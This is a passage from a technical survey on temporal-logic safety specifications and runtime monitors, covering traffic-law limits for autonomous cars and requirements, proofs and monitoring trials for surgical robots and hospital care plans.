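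How strict a limit should be depends on its purpose. Yu and colleagues point out that limits from physical models tend to be cautious. This suits a car's own planning, because keeping more distance than the law requires is legal. If the same limit were used for penalties, it would punish many drivers who have done nothing unusual, so Yu and colleagues prefer penalty limits that match what most drivers do. Common bad habits could then become the standard. In their data, most drivers who changed lanes left less than the RSS distance. The researchers therefore want public authorities and other stakeholders to help set the final limits, and suggest that self-driving cars may eventually need their own, more detailed traffic laws.

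For now, these formulas are most defensible as a manufacturer's stated interpretation of the law. A car can follow that interpretation and a monitor can check whether it does, but a court can still decide that the circumstances required something else.

### Use by regulators and manufacturers

None of these works, the latest from 2026, reports that a regulator, standards body or manufacturer has adopted its formulas. ISO 34502 describes its scenarios in words and diagrams, and the STL version is the researchers' own interpretation. The German and Chinese formulas also have no legal force.

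Companies have nevertheless taken part in the research. Intel supported the RSS encoding with a gift, and BMW paid for part of the work on German law. Employees of Mitsubishi Electric co-wrote the ISO 34502 paper, and two of the priority-based planner's authors work at the car parts supplier ZF. This shows that companies are interested in the method, but not that any of them uses it to approve vehicles. Some may use such formulas internally without publishing them.

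Maierhofer and colleagues think regulators probably cannot certify self-driving cars for mixed traffic without rules like theirs. Certification would need some precise account of lawful driving, but it could also rely on test scenarios, numerical limits in ordinary regulations or accident statistics.

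## Requirements for surgical robots

Engineers can formalise traffic law for autonomous vehicles, while researchers have drawn requirements for surgical robots from accident reports, descriptions of surgical tasks and a survey of surgeons. The MTL formulas they have written so far are illustrations. They have used other logics for proofs, and their monitors have mostly compared signals with learned limits. A monitor that ran during a real operation in Utrecht checked a formula with no time interval.

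### What goes wrong

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports about robots for minimally invasive surgery, made to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. US surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic procedures in that period, so there were about six reports per thousand procedures.

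The table shows the main kinds of malfunction, some of which occurred together. The last column lists a signal that could reveal each one.

| Malfunction | Reports | Of which injuries | Signal a monitor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | Video that shows the piece |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | A measurement of stray current |
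| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | The surgeon's commands and the robot's movements |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | The robot's error codes |
| Loss or blurring of video | 275 | 18 | The video itself |

Unintended operation is the easiest of these to express in MTL. With an illustrative limit of 0.2 seconds, the rule

G (tip-moving → O[0,0.2] command)

forbids an instrument from moving unless the surgeon commanded a movement just before. The category also includes instruments that did not work, which call for a deadline in the other direction: G (command → F[0,0.2] tip-moving).

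The robot's own safety checks raise system errors, and in 330 of the 536 reports of these errors, the surgical team had to finish the operation without the robot. A monitor that halts the robot at every alarm could cause more such interruptions.

The reports undercount malfunctions. The rate calculated from them is 0.46% of procedures, while hospitals that published their own figures found 3% on average. The reports also contain little information about causes. In a manual review of 86 deaths, half were attributed in the reports to the inherent risks of surgery, and 27 had no usable cause recorded. Of 410 injury reports, 62% involved a malfunction and 7% a mistake by the surgeon or staff, but Alemzadeh and colleagues note that people are less likely to report events that don't involve the device.

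### Three formulas for a puncture

The force limit and the needle rule from earlier examples belong to a set of three formulas that Hoxha and colleagues wrote for a robot arm that punctures tissue:

G[0,30] (not puncturing → force ≤ 10)

F[0,40] (stopped and in region)

G[0,40] (10 < speed < 20)

They adapted the force limit and the target region from *Formal Verification of Plans* (Muradore, Bresolin and colleagues, 2011), an article about robots that perform simple surgical tasks autonomously. They added the speed limits themselves.

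If "stopped" means that the speed is zero, the last two formulas contradict each other. One requires the needle to stop at some moment in the 40 seconds, and the other requires its speed to stay above 10 throughout the same 40 seconds. They still contradict each other if "stopped" allows for sensor noise, because any sensible threshold is far below 10. The speed formula also fails at time zero if the arm starts from rest.

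An automatic contradiction check would miss this problem if it treated "stopped" as a separate yes-or-no signal, because nothing would connect "stopped" with "speed". The engineer has to add that connection, for example as G (stopped → speed = 0).

An obvious repair is to require the speed only until the needle stops:

(10 < speed < 20) U[0,40] (stopped and in region).

This still cannot work on a real arm. The speed of a physical arm falls from 10 to zero through all the values in between, and at those moments the speed is too low but the needle hasn't stopped. A workable version keeps the upper limit throughout and applies the lower limit only during the approach:

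G[0,40] (speed < 20 and (approaching → speed > 10)) and F[0,40] (stopped and in region).

Someone then has to define "approaching" so that it excludes the first and last moments of the movement.

The three formulas also leave gaps. The force limit ends after 30 seconds and the other two requirements after 40, so if all three describe one operation, nothing limits the force in the last ten seconds. The force limit exempts the puncture, although Hoxha and colleagues warn that a wrong force or angle at that step could harm the patient. A fourth formula could cover the puncture, such as G[0,40] (puncturing → force ≤ 15 and angle-error ≤ 5), with a surgeon choosing the limits.

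### Proofs about a puncture and a virtual wall

*Formal verification of robotic surgery tasks by reachability analysis* (Bresolin, Geretti and colleagues, 2015), which shares some authors with the 2011 article, analyses a model of the puncture. The model is a hybrid automaton, which switches between steps with different equations of motion. The robot plans its steps from data collected before the operation, and the analysis has to show that the plan succeeds despite uncertainty in the model. The paper expresses the requirements as questions about which states the model can reach, and uses the tool Ariadne to study how the controller's settings and measurement errors affect safety. An earlier paper, *Verification of Robotic Surgery Tasks by Reachability Analysis* (2014), compares several tools on the same task.

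A proof showed that the control algorithm of an experimental skull-surgery robot was flawed. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool, and the robot senses how hard the surgeon pushes and moves the tool accordingly. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a safe region with flat virtual walls, called virtual fixtures, which the tip of the tool must not cross. As the tip gets close to a wall, the robot slows it down.

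The original control method slowed the tip in every direction near a wall, even when the surgeon was pulling away from it. The revised method therefore reduces only the part of the velocity directed at the wall. Within a slow zone of thickness D, the robot keeps the fraction d/D of that part, where d is the distance to the wall. If there are several walls, it applies the correction for each one in turn.

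*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) analysed this method with quantified differential dynamic logic. A formula in this logic contains a model of the control program and the physics, and states what holds after every possible run of that model, whereas an MTL formula describes only the resulting traces. In MTL, the safety requirement for each wall would simply be G (distance ≥ 0), where negative distances are on the unsafe side. But Kouskoulas and colleagues wanted a single proof for any number of walls, so they needed a logic that can refer to every wall in a list.

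Slowing the tool's tip near a single wall is provably safe if the controller reacts instantly. The real controller can take up to 18.2 milliseconds to react, and in that time a tip moving at 100 millimetres per second travels 1.8 millimetres. If the slow zone is 1 millimetre thick, the tip can cross it before the robot reacts. The controller therefore has to predict where the tip will be at the end of each step.

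Even with prediction, the method is unsafe when two walls meet at an acute angle. Suppose walls A and B meet at 60 degrees and the tip is in the corner, touching both. The surgeon pushes the tip along wall B, so that it approaches wall A at 10 millimetres per second.

1. The correction for wall A removes the motion towards A. The remaining motion runs along A and approaches B at 5 millimetres per second.
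2. The correction for wall B removes the motion towards B. The remaining motion runs along B and approaches A at 2.5 millimetres per second.

After the robot applies both corrections, the tip passes through wall A. The designers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but didn't know its practical effect. Kouskoulas and colleagues found this counterexample when one case of their proof failed.

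The redesigned controller multiplies the whole velocity by a factor between 0 and 1. If the tip is 1 millimetre from a wall and would travel 1.8 millimetres towards it in the next step, a factor of about 0.55 makes it just reach the wall. A factor for another wall can only slow the tip further, so it cannot undo this protection. In the corner example, the factor is zero and the tip stops. The controller applies this damping only when the tip is heading for a wall, so the surgeon can still pull away freely, but the tip sticks to a wall instead of sliding along it. A computer checked the proof that this design is safe for any number of walls.

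Such proofs take considerable work. The proof for a single wall in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) has 1,582 steps and took 19 minutes to check on a laptop. The proofs use a simplified relation between the surgeon's force and the tool's speed, and they cannot show that the walls are correctly placed in the patient's head.

A proof about a control algorithm doesn't cover the software around it either. Kazanzides, Kouskoulas and Shao (2011) examined how parts of a surgical robot's software share data such as sensor readings in *Applying Formal Methods to Prove Correctness of Surgical Robot Software*. The writing program changes a version number and then the data. The reading program checks the number before and after reading, and accepts the data if the number hasn't changed. When the researchers could not prove this method correct,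 they found that a program that starts reading just after the number changes reads the same number both times, even if the data changes in between. They fixed the flaw and completed the proof. Their logic has operators for the past, similar to O, but no durations.

### Limits that change with the surgical step

A movement that is correct in one step of an operation can be dangerous in the next. In *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh, 2019), operators used a Raven II research robot to carry a block to a container, simulating the removal of damaged tissue. If the gripper opened beyond about 0.8 radians while carrying the block, the block fell. Over the container, the gripper had to open at least that far to release it, so no single limit on the opening works for both steps.

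The monitor first identifies which step the robot is performing. It then checks the gripper's angle and position against the lowest and highest values seen in that step during correct runs. In MTL, each of these thresholds would be written as a formula like G (carrying → angle ≤ 0.8), with no time interval.

Yasar and colleagues learned the limits from ten correct runs by five beginners. They then altered the commands sent to the robot and checked on video whether the task failed. They tried the learned limits with and without a tolerance of one standard deviation.

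| Fault | Runs that failed | Tolerance | Failures predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 10 of 20 | None | 10 | 7 | 1.7 s |
| Sudden jump | 10 of 20 | One standard deviation | 0 | 0 | None |
| Dropped block | 6 of 16 | None | 6 | 2 | 14.4 s |
| Dropped block | 6 of 16 | One standard deviation | 6 | 1 | 11.4 s |

For jumps, the monitor either raised a false alarm in seven of the ten harmless runs or missed every failure. The test also favoured the monitor, because the researchers introduced faults into the same two quantities it checks.

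A rule with a duration might reduce the false alarms. Yasar and colleagues did not test one, but they observed that failures usually followed a long violation of the limits. With the rule G F[0,0.5] (carrying → angle ≤ 0.8), a monitor would raise an alarm only when the gripper had been too far open for half a second.

Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, replaced the limits with neural networks. One network recognises the current gesture, such as pushing a needle through tissue, and another that specialises in this gesture judges whether it contains an error. They used two sets of data:

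- 39 recordings of suturing practice from JIGSAWS, a public collection of exercises on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. The researchers labelled 144 of the 793 gestures as erroneous.
- 115 simulated runs of the block task on the Raven II, with and without artificial faults.

The table compares these networks with a single network that isn't given the gesture. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors detected, and 1 is perfect.

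| Task | Knows the gesture | F1 score | Average time of detection | Errors detected early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | No | 0.72 | 0.22 s before | 35% |
| Suturing | Yes | 0.76 | 0.06 s after | 44% |
| Block task | No | 0.73 | 0.46 s after | 39% |
| Block task | Yes | 0.88 | 1.69 s after | 28% |

Knowing the gesture made detection more accurate but later on average. By the paper's definition, the negative values in its results mean that detection came after the error. The abstract describes these delays of 1,693 and 57 milliseconds as "reaction time" windows, which sounds like time left to act. The timing is also imprecise because the labels mark a whole gesture as erroneous even if the mistake happens near its end. Some "late" alarms may therefore have come before the mistake itself.

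### Long untimed formulas and short timed ones

*Run-time Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan for a project in Utrecht that aims to warn surgeons during operations on the oesophagus. It gives example requirements in LTL for finite recordings. One is that the surgeon should not stop for more than a few seconds, because a long pause may mean that something is going wrong.

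LTL again has to count samples. If "still" means that the instrument's position hasn't changed since the previous sample, a ban on being still for three samples is

G not (still and next (still and next still)).

The Utrecht formula has this form for m samples, with a separate chain for each of the three coordinates. At 30 samples per second, the rate of the JIGSAWS recordings, a limit of three seconds means m = 90. The formula then contains 270 comparisons and 267 uses of "next". In MTL, the requirement is

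G F[0,3] moving.

The LTL and MTL versions can differ at the end of a recording. If the surgeon holds still for the last second, the LTL formula is not violated, because the chain of samples is incomplete. The MTL formula can fail, unless its outer interval ends three seconds before the recording does. Both versions also need a tolerance, since a sensor rarely reports exactly the same position 90 times in a row. For example, "moving" could mean a speed above half a millimetre per second.

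Another Utrecht formula describes hesitation as a speed above a limit at one sample, below it at the next and above it again at the one after. At 30 samples per second, this detects a slow moment of about a thirtieth of a second but misses a pause of half a second. An MTL version could allow a second for each change:

G not (fast and F[0,1] (slow and F[0,1] fast)).

This would also count the normal slowing before a change of direction as hesitation. The time interval removes the dependence on sampling, but a surgeon still has to define what counts as hesitation.

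In this first study, the researchers monitored two stitches on the research version of the da Vinci.

### What surgeons want a monitor to watch

For the next study, *Run-time verification of robot-assisted surgery using visual input*, Gogoladze, van Jaarsveld and colleagues surveyed 32 surgeons at an international course. Seven had performed more than 100 robotic operations on the oesophagus, and the other 25 counted as trainees. The surgeons rated the benefit of a warning system at 4.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then chose from eleven events that the system might report. The table shows eight of these events with illustrative formulas.

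| Event | Chosen by | Possible formula |
|---|---|---|
| Too much force on tissue | 81% | G (force ≤ 10) |
| Active energy source too near a vital structure | 75% | G (energy-on → distance ≥ 5) |
| Instrument hits a vital structure | 75% | G (distance > 0) |
| Irregular movement | 75% | The hesitation rule, among others |
| Gauze or needle left in the body | 66% | G (closing → not gauze) |
| Heated instrument active outside the camera view | 63% | G (energy-on → in-view) |
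| Camera moves away from active bleeding | 41% | G (bleeding → bleeding-in-view) |
| Instrument leaves the camera view | 34% | G in-view |

In this form, only the irregular movement requirement needs a time interval. The other requirements would need one only to tolerate brief violations, as in the earlier camera rules.

The paper gives its own LTL formula for gauze:

G not (gauze U (suturing and gauze)).

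The "until" has no effect here. If suturing and gauze ever occur together, the part in brackets is true at that moment, and if they never do, it is never true, so the formula means the same as G not (suturing and gauze). It would raise an alarm whenever the surgeon sutures anything while gauze is present, even in the middle of an operation when the gauze is supposed to be there. The version in the table applies only when the surgeon closes the wound.

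### Fifteen minutes in an operating theatre

Gogoladze and colleagues then ran a monitor for 15 minutes of a stomach cancer operation that lasted more than two hours at the University Medical Center Utrecht. A neural network identified four types of instrument in the da Vinci's video, and a monitoring program checked the LTL formula G in-view, meaning that all four are always visible. The researchers showed the surgeon no warnings because they only wanted to find out whether such monitoring was feasible.

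The system kept up with 25 frames per second, which allows 40 milliseconds per frame. It took 31 milliseconds on average and 36 at most. The monitoring program never took more than 6.1 milliseconds, and the network took most of the rest. The computer had a modest laptop graphics card, so better hardware should leave time for more complicated formulas.

The monitor reported frequent violations. Some were real, and others were false alarms that occurred because the network missed an instrument. To measure the network's accuracy, the researchers compared its output with an expert's labels on 30 frames.

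| Instrument | Frames in which it was visible | Missed by the network | Reported when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Forceps | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Suction and irrigation | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Vessel sealer | 18 | 0 | 2 |

The network missed 3 of 61 visible instruments, or 5%. With so few frames this rate is uncertain, but it is far above the 0.1% assumed in the earlier false-alarm calculation. At 25 frames per second, the network would miss each visible instrument in more than one frame per second on average. It also detected an instrument in 11 of the 59 cases where it was absent, and each such error can hide a real violation. The network was trained on videos of a different operation, which may have reduced its accuracy.

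The expert's labels also suggest that the formula was too strict. On average, only two of the four instruments were visible, and the forceps were absent from 19 of the 30 frames, so even a perfect network would have reported a violation in at least those 19. A surgeon doesn't use every instrument at once, and an instrument outside the body poses no danger. The relevant requirement is closer to G (inserted → in-view), evaluated separately for each instrument, but checking it would require data on which instruments are inside the patient.

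Gogoladze and colleagues consider the network accurate enough for this requirement, but say further studies must establish how many false alarms surgeons would accept. They also plan to try other monitoring tools, including RTAMT, which would let them use STL formulas with time intervals.

### Closed sensors, moving tissue and different surgeons

The trial tested one of the requirements less popular with surgeons, because the monitor had no access to the robot's sensors. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci, doesn't open the sensors to users or researchers. The research version does provide sensor data, but it runs only on old hardware that hospitals no longer use. The researchers therefore could not check the force on tissue, the surgeons' most common choice. A manufacturer could solve this problem by providing access to the sensors, but a better logic would not help. Surgeons at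 the console cannot judge this force by touch either, because the robot doesn't transmit resistance.

Video could in principle reveal collisions, irregular movements and neglected bleeding, but the network would have to recognise organs as well as instruments. This is difficult because soft tissue moves with every breath and heartbeat and changes shape as the surgeon cuts. These changes can also make virtual walls inaccurate if they are fixed before the operation. If an organ moves by 5 millimetres with each breath, a wall that matches its position at one moment is wrong by up to 5 millimetres at another.

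Even with perfect measurements, a fixed safe distance is hard to choose. Gogoladze and colleagues point out that a warning at the moment an instrument touches the aorta comes too late, while a warning at one centimetre is no help because the surgeon often has to work closer than that. They suggest taking the surgical step and the instrument's speed and direction into account. One simple possibility is

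G (distance > 0.5 × approach-speed),

which gives about half a second of warning if the speed stays constant. An instrument approaching at 10 millimetres per second would trigger it at 5 millimetres, and one approaching at 1 millimetre per second at half a millimetre.

The two research groups disagree about how much the limits should depend on the surgeon. Yasar and colleagues accept that surgeons have different styles but argue that the safe limits for a given step should be the same for everyone. Gogoladze and colleagues note that movements too aggressive for one surgeon may be normal for another who is very successful, and want to learn each surgeon's usual pattern from recordings.

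A limit shared by all surgeons suits force and distance, because how much force tissue can bear doesn't depend on who is operating. A pattern learned from the individual surgeon is better for detecting unusual tiredness or tension. But it cannot show that the surgeon's usual technique is safe, and a monitor that learned a bad habit would classify it as normal. Seniority is not a reliable guide to safe technique either, since experts did not always receive the highest scores in the JIGSAWS exercises.

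### Devices and care plans outside surgery

Some other medical devices are easier to monitor because their requirements depend on one or two numbers. The requirements for an artificial pancreas mainly concern blood glucose, which a sensor measures directly. The earlier tests of a pacemaker model and of a daily limit on high glucose written with the counting operator were simulations, and neither involved a robot that touches tissue.

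Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards*, propose writing a patient's care plan in STL. A mobile robot would visit the patient, take measurements and check them against the plan. Their example is a patient with high blood pressure who takes pills at 7:00 and 21:00. The pressure should respond between one and three hours after each pill, which can be written as

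G (pill → F[1,3] pressure-drop),

with time in hours. Each scheduled measurement must also be between 110 and 140, and the patient must take exactly two pills a day.

They illustrate the monitor with an invented day:

| Time | Event | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 8:55 | Blood pressure of 152 | −12 |
| 15:00 | Measurement breaks off after 9 seconds | −21 |
| 21:02 | Extra pill, two minutes after the scheduled one | −8 |

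The monitor is supposed to rank alerts by robustness, but the robustness values have different units. The −12 is the distance from the upper limit for blood pressure, while the other two values concern a failed measurement and a pill count. Ranking them by size would put the failed measurement ahead of a possible overdose.

The last alert has a timing problem too. Franchini and colleagues partly attribute the alert to the missing drop in pressure after the extra pill. But the window for that drop ends at 0:02, so at 21:02 only the pill count can have failed. They acknowledge elsewhere that a monitor has to wait for such a window to end. They also say that the system is not in use and would need studies with real devices, patients and staff.

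### Autonomous robots and approval

In 2020, Yasar and Alemzadeh placed current surgical robots at level 0 of autonomy, because the robots only carry out the surgeon's commands. Research on autonomous surgery has used formal methods other than MTL, such as reachability analysis of automatic puncturing. *Safety in Automated Surgery with the da Vinci Robot* describes automatic controllers for a first-generation da Vinci, including one for work on a beating heart. Mathematical barriers around unsafe areas guarantee, within the model, that the tool never enters those areas. Like the virtual walls, these barriers express a requirement of the form "always outside this area", with no deadline.

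Autonomy would make the response to a violation more important. When a surgeon is operating, a monitor can issue a warning and leave the decision to the surgeon. An autonomous robot needs a fallback, and stopping is not always safe. A needle that stops halfway through a puncture can injure the patient as the tissue moves around it. The robot's specification would have to include how it withdraws the needle and by when, and MTL can express this kind of requirement.

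None of these works reports that a regulator or manufacturer has accepted a temporal-logic formula as evidence of a surgical robot's safety. In 2011, Kazanzides and colleagues listed standards for the safety of medical devices (IEC 60601), their software (IEC 62304) and risk management (ISO 14971), and described the focus of these standards as process, traceability and testing. A formula could fit these standards as a precise test criterion that engineers can trace to a written requirement. Yasar and colleagues list how such monitors will affect the regulation of robots as an open question. A warning system could itself need approval, because a false alarm at the wrong moment can distract a surgeon.
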